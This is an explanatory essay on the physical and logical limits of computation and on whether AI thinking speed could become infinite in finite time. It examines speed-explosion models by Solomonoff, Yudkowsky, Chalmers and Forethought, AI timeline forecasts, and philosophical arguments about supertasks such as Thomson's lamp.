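# Physical limits on computation and the idea of infinitely fast machine thought

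## What it would mean to think infinitely fast

A computer is a physical object, and each step of its work takes time and energy. The physical limits on computation determine how short those steps can be, how much information a given amount of matter can hold, and how much heat a calculation must give off. Physicists and computer scientists have studied these limits for more than half a century. The limits follow from very general laws, so they apply even to machines that nobody has designed yet. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Lloyd derived upper limits for a one-kilogram computer from little more than the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant.

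These limits bear on the debate about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capability rises rapidly far beyond the human level. Some arguments for one include a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster machines in ever-shorter cycles. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gave an example in which speed and intelligence increase "beyond any finite level" within four years, but added that currently accepted physics would not let the process continue indefinitely. "Beyond any finite level" can mean several things, and an objection to one meaning may not apply to another.

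### Speed and throughput

A bit is a binary digit, a 0 or a 1. An operation is one elementary change to bits. For example, NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, while AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. A logic gate is a device that performs an operation. Any real program consists of an enormous number of operations, many of which depend on the results of others. Serial speed is the number of steps per second a machine can take when each step needs the result of the previous one. Parallel throughput is the total number of operations per second across everything the machine does at once.

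Ten washing machines can finish ten loads in the time one machine needs for one, but each load still takes just as long, because the rinse cannot start until the wash has ended. Likewise, a company that doubles the number of chips behind its chatbot can serve twice as many customers, but each of them may wait just as long for an answer.

Lloyd found the same trade-off in fundamental physics. A fixed supply of energy limits the total number of operations per second. If the energy is spread evenly over N gates, each gate can run at 1/N of the speed that a single gate could reach with all of it, so the total stays the same. The maximum speed of one chain of reasoning therefore depends on how the machine divides its energy as well as on the limit on total operations.

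*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) applies the distinction to an imagined society of software minds that receives more and more computing power. If the extra power only adds minds, no individual speeds up, although the society may invent more per year. If it speeds up the minds together with their simulated surroundings, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can observe the outside world, which then appears to slow down.

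The speed of a machine's thought therefore has to be measured against external time, which is time as measured by clocks outside the computer. Subjective speed-up is the number of human-equivalent years of thinking a machine does in one year of external time. A machine with a speed-up of 1,000 does a century of thinking in about five weeks. The figure describes a single line of thought, so a thousand copies running in parallel at the human pace still have a speed-up of 1. It also does not measure the quality of the thinking. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so in his terms running a mind faster does not make it more intelligent.

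### Three claims

Let T be the date on the external calendar at which the series of speed-ups runs out. Someone who expects infinitely fast thought by then could mean any of these:

- (a) The machine's speed passes every finite level before T.
- (b) The machine takes infinitely many steps before T.
- (c) At T or later, a mind exists that has completed all of those steps.

Claim (a) means that for any speed-up, whether a million or a trillion, the machine runs faster than that at some moment before T. Its speed at each such moment is still finite, so the claim does not require a moment of infinite speed.

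Claim (b) concerns the number of steps the machine takes. At each moment before T it has taken only finitely many, but the whole period up to T contains infinitely many. Philosophers call completing infinitely many distinct steps in a finite time a supertask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) credits the word to a 1954 paper by the philosopher J. F. Thomson. The idea sounds contradictory mainly to someone who confuses "in finitely many steps" with "in finite time", which Müller's *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2011) distinguishes.

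Claim (c) adds somebody at the far end who has done all this thinking and could report on it.

Claim (c) requires (b). For a machine that takes its steps one after another, (b) also requires (a). *Supertasks*, by the philosopher of science Norton, gives the example of a runner who covers half of a course, then half of what remains, and so on, stopping after each stretch to plant a flag. If each flag takes one unit of time, the planting alone takes 1 + 1 + 1 + ... units, so the runner never finishes. If the planting times shrink to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the whole run, including the planting, takes two units. Any fixed minimum duration for a step therefore rules out infinitely many steps in a finite time.

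### How steeply the speed must rise

Speed can grow without bound while the amount of thinking stays finite, so the reverse does not hold. Suppose the speed is C/(T − t)^p, where t is the external time, C is a constant and p is a positive number that sets how sharply the speed climbs as t approaches T. The speed passes any level M once T − t falls below (C/M)^(1/p). This always happens before T, so the speed diverges for every positive p. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity in an equation grows without bound as a finite date approaches.

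The number of steps is the area under the speed curve. Integrating from time 0 up to a time t just short of T gives different results on either side of p = 1:

- For p below 1, the total approaches C × T^(1−p)/(1 − p), a finite number.
- For p equal to 1, the total is C × ln(T/(T − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches T.
- For p above 1, the total is C/(p − 1) × [1/(T − t)^(p−1) − 1/T^(p−1)], which also grows without limit, and faster.

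With p below 1 the curve does shoot up to infinity, but the spike is so thin that it encloses only a finite area.

Suppose T is four years from now and the machine starts at the human pace. A subjective year here counts as some fixed, very large number of serial steps, so infinitely many steps and an infinite amount of subjective time are the same thing.

| | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
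| Subjective speed-up at time t | 2/√(4 − t) | 4/(4 − t) |
| External time left when speed-up reaches 1,000 | about 2 minutes | about 35 hours |
| Subjective years of thought by then | 7.992 | 27.6 |
| External time left when speed-up reaches 1,000,000 | about 0.13 milliseconds | about 2 minutes |
| Subjective years of thought by then | 7.999992 | 55.3 |
| Subjective years of thought before T | 8 | no finite total |

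The machine with p = 1/2 gets a total of eight years of thought out of four calendar years. When it passes a millionfold speed-up, it has about four subjective minutes left. With p = 1, every further thousandfold gain in speed adds another 27.6 subjective years, without end. Even so, one nanosecond before T this machine has done less than 160 years of thinking. The rest of its infinite thinking time falls within that last nanosecond, where one would expect a physical limit to interfere.

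Values of p just under 1 can still give a long subjective life. If thought starts at the human pace, the total subjective time is T/(1 − p). For T = 4 years, that is 40 years at p = 0.9 and 400 years at p = 0.99.

The calculation for p = 1/2 treats speed as a smooth rate, but a digital machine takes whole steps. If it takes only finitely many before T, each lasting some positive time, its speed never exceeds that of its quickest step. So for a digital machine the smooth curve must be wrong just before T, and when p is below 1, even claim (a) is true only of the idealised curve.

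*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) includes an equation in which a population stays finite at the critical date T while its growth rate goes to infinity as 1/(T − t)^(1/2). If the population is replaced with the number of steps taken, the same equation describes the machine with eight years to think.

### Doublings that add up to four years

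Speed-explosion arguments usually come as a list of doublings instead of a smooth curve. In Chalmers's example each new generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and takes two subjective years to design. The first generation, working at the human pace, needs two years of external time. The next works twice as fast and needs one year, and the one after that needs six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

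This is a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed fraction k of the one before. When k is between 0 and 1, the sum is the first term divided by (1 − k), here 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4. The running totals for the machines are 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 years and so on, getting arbitrarily close to 4 but always staying below it. Norton uses the same formula to show that an idealised ball can bounce infinitely many times and still come to rest at a definite time.

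Each of the infinitely many generations contributes two subjective years, so the subjective total has no limit. This is the p = 1 case with growth in steps, and the speed-up just after each doubling is exactly 4/(4 − t). According to Hutter, when computing power grows hyperbolically, an endless subjective future fits into a finite amount of external time, and to the software minds the outside world seems to slow to a halt.

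A quicker schedule would produce less thought. Suppose each doubling took a quarter of the external time of the one before. The singularity would arrive sooner, after 2 + 1/2 + 1/8 + ... = 2⅔ calendar years. But the subjective time per generation would be 2 years, 1 year, 1/2 year and so on, so the machines would reach T after only four years of thought. (This is p = 1/2 again.) If speeds double at each stage, infinite thought requires each stage to last at least half as long as the one before. Ever-shorter doublings alone establish at most (a).

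Real data can follow such a curve for a long time without ever reaching infinity. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. A historian quoted by Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says its projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. They then diverged from the actual population because people were having fewer children, and the date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Johansen and Sornette hold that singularities are mathematical idealisations that do not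 occur in nature but signal a coming change of regime. The formula's failure shows that a good fit to the past is weak evidence for (a), because what matters is whether the mechanism behind the growth can continue, but one failure cannot show that every such curve must stop short of infinity.

### Reaching the end

Even if (b) were true and a machine took infinitely many steps before T, (c) would not follow. In *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, the philosopher Benacerraf (1962) imagined a genie who runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks so that its height stays proportional to the distance left. At the halfway point the genie is half its original height, and at 7/8 of the way it is an eighth. It occupies every point before 1 but not 1 itself, because by then it has shrunk to nothing. A full description of every moment before the end therefore does not determine what happens at the end.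 Benacerraf called a supertask followed by one more task a "super-duper-task", and argued that Thomson had described only a supertask but kept asking about a super-duper-task.

Norton's accelerating spaceship is more like the doubling machine. It doubles its speed after half a minute, again after three quarters of a minute, and so on, covering the same distance in each interval. After one minute it has travelled an infinite distance, and it is nowhere, because every point in space is a finite distance from where it started. The doubling machine accumulates thought in the same way, adding two years' worth in each interval. It is hard to say whether such a mind would exist at T, or what it would be like.

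Part of the difficulty is that "completed" can mean either performing a final action or carrying out every step, a distinction made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The two always coincide for finite tasks, but an infinite series of steps has no final one, so (c) can only mean that the mind has carried out every step. Müller calls the missing link between what happens during the series and what is true afterwards the "Benacerraf gap", and argues that anyone who wants an answer from a machine that runs such a series has to bridge it. Much of that dispute concerns two imagined devices: Thomson's lamp, which someone switches on and off infinitely often in two minutes, and the Zeno machine, a computer whose steps each take half as long as the one before.

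A ceiling on serial speed would therefore rule out all three claims, while an argument that no mind could emerge at T would rule out only (c). Even the ceiling works only if the machine and the people waiting for it share a clock. *Malament-Hogarth Spacetimes and Non-Turing Computability*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, describes a machine that takes infinitely many steps over an infinite time on its own clock, without ever speeding up, while curved spacetime lets a distant observer receive the result after a finite wait. The question is which of (a), (b) and (c) fails, whether logic or physics makes it fail, and what one has to assume about energy, memory, space and time to show this.

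## The argument that machine thinking speed reaches infinity

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who had put it into equations 25 years earlier. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from the fact that computer scientists were halving the cost of a given amount of computing about every four years. Once machines could do that work, cheaper computing would make it possible to run more of them, and they would lower the cost further.

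### Solomonoff's equations

Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at time zero, and time t runs in years. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff assumed that

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by what each dollar buys. If R = 1, a year's spending at time-zero prices buys machines equal in capacity to the whole human community. The second equation makes the rate of improvement in x proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size 1 doubles x every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. A community of constant size 2 doubles x every two years.

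The two equations combine into one. Since d(ln x)/dt is the same as (dx/dt)/x, the second gives dx/dt = Acx. Multiplying both sides by R and putting dc/dt in place of Rx on the right gives

d(Rx)/dt = Ac × dc/dt

The right-hand side is the rate of change of Ac²/2, so Rx and Ac²/2 always differ by the same constant. At time zero Rx is R and c is 1, so the constant is R − A/2. Putting dc/dt in place of Rx once more gives Solomonoff's result:

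dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

If R is zero, c stays at 1 forever. If R is positive, however small, c grows, and the c² term soon dominates. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is proportional to c, so every doubling takes the same time. Here the rate is roughly proportional to c², and once c is large, going from c to 2c takes about 1/(Ac) years. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before, and c goes to infinity at a finite date T.

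T is the integral of dc/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 to infinity. This works out as (2/A) × arctan(a)/a, where a² = 2R/A − 1. For R = 0.01 that a² is negative, and the formula becomes (2/A) × artanh(b)/b, where b² = 1 − 2R/A. The results differ a little from the dates Solomonoff printed:

| R | T as printed | T from the integral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
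| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His dates are all five to seven weeks late. He does not explain how he got them, but solving the equation numerically in small steps would cause an error like this, because the curve steepens within each step. The error does not affect his argument. In both columns the date depends little on money, since cutting the spending a hundredfold delays the infinity by only 17 years.

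The middle row is Solomonoff's own scenario. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, roughly equivalent to the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. After 40 years of falling prices they would cost $100 million, which puts time zero at about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R = 0.1. In the exact solution, the community reaches twice its original size after 5.3 years, ten times after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years, six weeks before T. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years.

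The total amount of research done also diverges. It is the area under the curve of c, which by the second equation equals (ln x)/A. Close to T, c is about 2/(A(T − t)), so the total grows like (2/A) × ln(1/(T − t)), the same logarithmic divergence as in the p = 1 case. Each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold, the community adds 26.6 years of research, measured at the pace of the original human community. With R = 0.1, it has done about 466 such years one nanosecond before T.

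The quantity that reaches infinity in Solomonoff's equations is c, which measures capacity rather than speed. He increased it by buying duplicates of a machine with human-level ability, so a community of infinitely many minds, each thinking at the human pace, would satisfy the equations. Chalmers notes in passing that Solomonoff's article also contains what might be called a "population explosion", and the equations describe that more directly than faster thought. In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that one large machine would achieve more than the same capacity divided among separate researchers, because its parts could share everything they knew. But his equations have no term for this difference in productivity.

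Solomonoff did not believe that thinking speed would actually become infinite. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past reductions in cost had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

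### Researchers running on their own chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, made the argument explicitly about speed. In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, he supposed that computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. After AI reaches human equivalence, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, the series Chalmers later used. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a post to a mailing list of technological optimists, Yudkowsky (1996) concluded that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

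The four-year figure is based on each improvement arriving all at once at the end of its two subjective years. If speed instead rises smoothly at the same average rate, it still reaches infinity, but after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step. Yudkowsky replied that increasing speed would outpace the difficulty of any task, however it grew. This is right about tasks other than increasing the machine's own speed, because a machine with unlimited subjective time can finish any finite job. But if each doubling of speed takes more than twice as much subjective work as the one before, it also takes more external time, and the series has no finite sum. Yudkowsky had assumed that the work per doubling stays constant. Hanson (1996) responded that computer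 power is not the same as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument about the doublings. Leitl (1996), another participant, denied even the starting point, arguing that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that chipmakers would soon reach the limits of the process they used to print circuits on silicon.

Yudkowsky (2008) made the more detailed argument 12 years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which distinguished engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, each chip generation would take perhaps 19 months instead of 18, and that computers from ten years in the future would save them about a month. The feedback from chips to engineers was therefore weak. He then imagined that the engineers, their customers and the rest of the economy were software running on the chips they produced,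 with robots fast enough to keep up. In that case, chips six doublings ahead of schedule would make the whole civilisation develop 64 times as fast by the outside calendar.

Let y be the subjective time that has passed and suppose, as in Moore's law, that computer speed grows exponentially with it. In suitable units the speed is e^y. Speed is also the rate at which subjective time passes, so

dy/dt = e^y

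Dividing by e^y and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Subjective time goes to infinity as t approaches C, and the speed is 1/(C − t), which is again the p = 1 case.

The method works for any other research curve. If S(y) is the speed that engineers achieve after y years of subjective work, then dy/dt = S(y), and the external time needed for an endless subjective future is the integral of dy/S(y). This integral is finite for S = e^y and also for S = y², so the argument does not need exponential progress. For S = y it is infinite, and the civilisation speeds up forever without reaching infinite speed at any date. Yudkowsky also considered a curve that goes flat for ten subjective years. The engineers live through those years at a constant speed, and outside observers see a pause, which is shorter if the engineers were already running faster.

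Yudkowsky said this scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He wrote that infinite computation in finite time is impossible unless physical law differs in character from the current standard model. He also thought the scenario left out the interesting problem, since it made minds faster without making them better. One commenter objected that the model omits things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

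### Adding intelligence to speed

Chalmers brought some growth in intelligence back into the argument. In his four-year series, each generation is "not only twice as fast but 10% more intelligent" than the last, so both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

Speed and intelligence grow at very different rates. After n generations, speed has grown by a factor of 2^n and intelligence by 1.1^n, so intelligence grows only as about the 0.14th power of speed. After 20 generations, the machines are a million times as fast and 6.7 times as intelligent, if a ratio of intelligence means anything. (Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that a suitable measure exists.) Intelligence first exceeds 1,000 times its starting level in generation 73, about 13 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) before the four years end. Nearly all of the growth in intelligence therefore depends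 on speeds far beyond those in the early generations. If speed had a ceiling, intelligence would still rise, but each 10% gain would take a fixed amount of external time, so intelligence would grow exponentially and never reach infinity.

Chalmers thinks that finite energy would stop the process even in a classical universe, so his caveat about physics does not depend on relativity or quantum mechanics. He still thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to approach the physical limits, whatever they are. He says that "singularity" in the strict sense means both go to infinity, but in the rest of his paper he uses the word for an intelligence explosion with or without a speed explosion. He also thinks software is a bigger obstacle to AI than hardware, which weakens any argument based on chip speed.

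The closest thing to a literal defence of infinite speed is Yudkowsky's 1996 article, which predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky had marked the article as obsolete and no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends. Solomonoff, the later Yudkowsky and Chalmers all derive the infinity from an assumption they expect to fail, but they disagree about which part of the argument is worth keeping without that assumption.

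### Software that improves on fixed hardware

Recent models apply the same feedback to software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if AI systems took over all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stayed constant. In its toy model, one artificial researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers it has doubled its own efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because good ideas become harder to find.

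If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes 1.5 times as many, the two researchers need three papers for the second doubling and finish in 1.5 months. Every doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total.

The general version uses a number r, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. This puts Hanson's 1996 objection in measurable form. If software capacity is proportional to W^r, where W is all the research done so far, and the software does the research, then dW/dt is proportional to W^r. The time needed for W to reach infinity is proportional to the integral of dW/W^r, which is finite only when r is greater than 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times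 as long as the last. When r is above 1, this ratio is between one half and one, so both software and total research reach infinity in a finite time.

Forethought looked for evidence about r in the history of algorithms. An analysis by the research group Epoch put it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess, through 1.1 for linear programming, to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, as in one of Forethought's examples:

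| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until infinity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | never |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 16 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 5.6 months |
| 2.4 | 33% shorter | 3.0 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

The range for image recognition alone runs from no singularity to one within three months. The data are also an imperfect match for the model. Epoch used the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort and measured the efficiency of training systems, while the toy model concerns the efficiency of running them.

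The infinity requires r to stay high enough through every later doubling, so even a reliable estimate that r was above 1 in the past would not establish it. With r = 3, the thirty-third doubling would take about one second. Each artificial researcher would by then run on less than a four-billionth of its original computing power, and at the infinity itself it would need none. Forethought expects physical limits to push r down before this could happen, though it is very unsure how far away those limits are. It uses the model to show that progress could be extremely fast before then. It also considers the objection that training a new system can take months, and replies that better algorithms could shorten training too. Its follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden, puts the chance that software progress accelerates after its initial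 jump at about 60%.

### Task lengths that go to infinity

The best-known forecasts that include a singularity concern an AI's time horizon rather than its thinking speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in its original data the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

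*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended this trend to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers at an AI company. It supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability in March 2025 and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, in which case "each successive doubling takes 10% less time".

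The sum is 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, even before any allowance for AI speeding up research. After n doublings the elapsed time is 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Solving for n gives the horizon t months after the start:

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

Lifland thought a horizon of ten years might be needed. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 16.3 doublings away. The curve reaches it in 37 months, while steady exponential growth would take 73 months.

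In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out this curve and found that the time at which it reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. That time, t, equals the first doubling time divided by the fractional reduction. A Reddit user reran the forecast with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and it still gave a median arrival date of 2035. On the accelerating curve alone, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the ten-year horizon by only about eight months. The formula gives nonsense for dates after the infinity, and when titotal entered 2030, the result was a complex number.

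As titotal accepts, the curve can still be a useful approximation over a short period, and Lifland and Jurkovic stop using it once the horizon is long enough. But they then need a reason to choose this curve over other superexponential (faster than exponential) curves, many of which, such as 2^(t²), stay finite at every date. The 10% reduction has little support but a large effect on the result. A reduction of 5% moves the infinity to 90 months, and one of 20% moves it to 22.5 months. The original forecast included no uncertainty in the figure, though Lifland later added some. He also agreed to drop a supporting argument about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that it implied slower growth.

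Lifland and Jurkovic's main conceptual argument was that going from one-week to one-year tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. But titotal doubts that this holds for AI, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. METR's data cannot settle the question yet, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

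The AI Futures Project has a better argument for some kind of infinity. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that if AI systems eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, their time horizon must become infinite at some finite date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies similar reasoning to software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI that keeps noticing and correcting its own mistakes can continue indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of its time horizon is easier than the last.

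This kind of infinity comes from the unit of measurement. If a runner chases a cyclist who has a head start, the time needed to catch up is the head start divided by the difference in their speeds. That time goes to infinity as the cyclist's speed rises to the runner's, even though both speeds are ordinary. Similarly, an AI could have an infinite time horizon while thinking at a modest speed. Such an infinity breaks no physical law, but it doesn't support the idea of infinitely fast thought.

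The AI Futures Project's model includes a feedback loop closer to Solomonoff's in its treatment of the period after AI takes over AI research. In the version published with *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the whole series would take 3⅓ times as long as its first doubling. The December 2025 version isolates the effect of better research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In its median case, each doubling from this source takes 20% longer than the last, and there is no singularity. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* version. These figures leave out the model's ceiling on intelligence, which keeps the full simulations finite.

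Since then, the time horizon has ceased to be the main measure. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate and 4.5 in Lifland's. Under the old 10% rule, those figures would put the infinity 40 or 45 months ahead. By August the forecasters preferred another measure, partly because people disagreed so strongly about whether the horizon trend was superexponential. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 for full automation of coding, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and the calculation involves no infinity. The same update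 also forecast a slower takeoff by including the time needed to retrain a model before it benefits from new software. A fixed minimum retraining time would rule out an infinite series of improvements in finite time.

The latest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had accelerated progress 1.7-fold, an outcome that had a probability of less than 4% in even their most aggressive model. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Two of their methods still allow for a singularity: a filtered version of the full model, which gives a median of February 2027, and a toy model by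 Davidson that assumes self-accelerating software progress. The others extend recent trends in research taste, automation and uplift, and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One assumes that the gain in uplift from each further step in AI capability keeps growing at a steady rate. Its curve rises faster than an exponential but is finite at every date.

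## Whether infinitely many steps can be completed without contradiction

Bertrand Russell described the timing of the speed explosion in a 1914 lecture in Boston. He said that a runner who takes 30 seconds to run the first half of a racecourse, 15 seconds to run the next quarter, and so on, finishes in one minute. In 1936 he applied the same timing to a man working through the digits of π. If the man's skill grew so fast that each operation took half as long as the one before, he could complete infinitely many operations in only twice the time the first one took. Russell thought this was "medically impossible" but not logically impossible. In *Accelerating Turing Machines*, Copeland (2002) says he thinks Russell was the first to describe this timing.

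If completing infinitely many steps involved a contradiction, claims (b) and (c) would be false whatever the machines were made of. For a digital machine, claim (a) would also be false, because a machine that takes only finitely many steps has a fastest step.

### Thomson's lamp

Thomson (1954), in *Tasks and Super-Tasks*, replied that Russell had assumed what he needed to explain. For any number n, one can imagine a machine that writes down the first n numbers in 2 − 1/2^(n−1) minutes, but it does not follow that one can imagine a machine that writes down all of them in two minutes. "An infinity of possible machines is not the possibility of an infinity-machine," he wrote. Similarly, someone who can always cut a piece of chocolate in two can make any finite number of pieces, but this does not mean they can make infinitely many.

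Arguing that an infinitely fast machine must be possible because a faster one is always possible would be a mistake of this kind. Chalmers avoids it by placing all the generations in a single history, with the nth finished after 4 − 4/2^n years. If every generation arrives on time, they all arrive before the end of the fourth year, and (b) follows. Thomson's distinction still matters for the evidence, because evidence that each doubling is possible on its own is not yet evidence that all of them can happen in one history.

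Thomson then tried to show that nobody could complete a supertask. He imagined a reading lamp with a single button, which turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp starts off. Someone takes one minute over the first press, half a minute over the second, a quarter of a minute over the third and so on, so all the presses are over after two minutes. Is the lamp then on or off? Thomson argued as follows:

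1. It is not on, because the person never turned it on without at once turning it off.
2. It is not off, because the person turned it on at the start and after that never turned it off without at once turning it on.
3. But it must be either on or off, which is a contradiction.

Thomson accepted that there was no last press of the lamp's button, but asked for the net result of all the presses, which seemed a fair question. If turning the lamp on adds 1 and turning it off subtracts 1, the result is the sum of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... Mathematicians who assign this series a sum use 1/2, but Thomson could not make sense of a lamp that was half on. He also imagined a machine that runs through all the digits of π in two minutes, connected to a dial that shows whether the latest digit is odd or even. He saw no possible answer to what the dial would show at the end.

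### Benacerraf's reply

Benacerraf imagined two people, Aladdin and Bernard, who both follow Thomson's instructions exactly. After two minutes, Aladdin's lamp is on and Bernard's is off. Both stories are consistent. The first two steps of Thomson's argument are true of every moment before the two minutes are up, but he asks about the lamp at the two-minute mark, which the instructions do not cover.

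He gave a parallel from arithmetic in which 1/2 is called foul, 1/4 fair, 1/8 foul, 1/16 fair and so on. The fractions get closer to 0, but whether 0 is fair or foul has no answer, because nobody has said how to label it. Someone copying Thomson's reasoning would wrongly conclude that 0 can't be either, since each foul number is followed by a fair one and vice versa.

To get a contradiction, Thomson needed the further premise that the lamp's state at two minutes follows logically from its earlier states. Benacerraf was willing to suppose that something like this is true of real lamps. But it would then be a fact about lamps, and a conflict with it would show only that this supertask is physically impossible, which he granted from the start because the parts would soon wear out. The NYU slides present Thomson's premises as two rules: whenever the lamp is off, it is on at some later time up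 to and including the end, and whenever it is on, it is off at some later time up to and including the end. The slides attribute the error to the words "and including". But even with those words, moments before the end are enough to satisfy both rules, so the rules imply nothing about the end itself.

Thomson later gave up his argument about the lamp. In a 1970 paper that Copeland quotes, he wrote, "This argument was worthless," and doubted that any simple knock-down argument could show a completed supertask to be self-contradictory. Copeland separately objects to Thomson's argument about the dial. One device can hold the voltage across a wire high and another can hold it low, but the voltage cannot be both at once. Likewise, the π machine and its dial might each be possible alone, even if they cannot work together as Thomson described.

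Benacerraf did not claim to have proved that supertasks are possible. In 1962 he suspected that the phrase "completed infinite sequence of tasks" has a clear meaning but that nobody could describe circumstances that would justify applying it. His other example of such a phrase was "thinking robot", though he remarked that computers had already made thinking robots much less unthinkable.

### States that settle

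The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton described two versions of a lamp that completes the supertask. In both, an idealised metal ball bounces on an electrical contact infinitely many times before coming to rest. In one circuit, the lamp is on whenever the ball touches the contact, so it flashes at every bounce and stays on once the ball is at rest. In the other, contact short-circuits the lamp, so it goes out at every bounce and stays off once the ball is at rest. Both lamps switch infinitely many times in a finite time and end in a definite state.

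Norton calls this a relative consistency proof. If the textbook mechanics of bouncing balls contains no contradiction, then a lamp switched infinitely many times can end up either on or off without contradiction. The mechanics is highly idealised. If the first bounce is a metre high and each bounce lasts half as long as the one before, each is a quarter as high as the last, and after 17 more bounces the height is less than the width of an atom. This does not weaken the proof, which concerns only whether the story contradicts itself.

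The ball has a final position because its height has a limit. A sequence has a limit if it eventually stays as close as we like to a single value. However small a distance we choose, the ball eventually stops rising that far above the contact, so the limit of its height is 0. The lamp's states have no limit because they keep alternating between off and on.

People expect a lamp to stay as they left it, which, as Norton points out, amounts to a rule that the latest switching determines the lamp's state. This rule works well in ordinary life, but it cannot be applied at the end of Thomson's two minutes because there is no last switching. A more general rule is that the state at any time is the limit of the states just before it. Combining this rule with the assumptions that the lamp is switched infinitely many times and is either on or off at the end does produce a contradiction. Earman and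 Norton's lamp avoids the contradiction because the general rule holds for the ball's position but not for the light.

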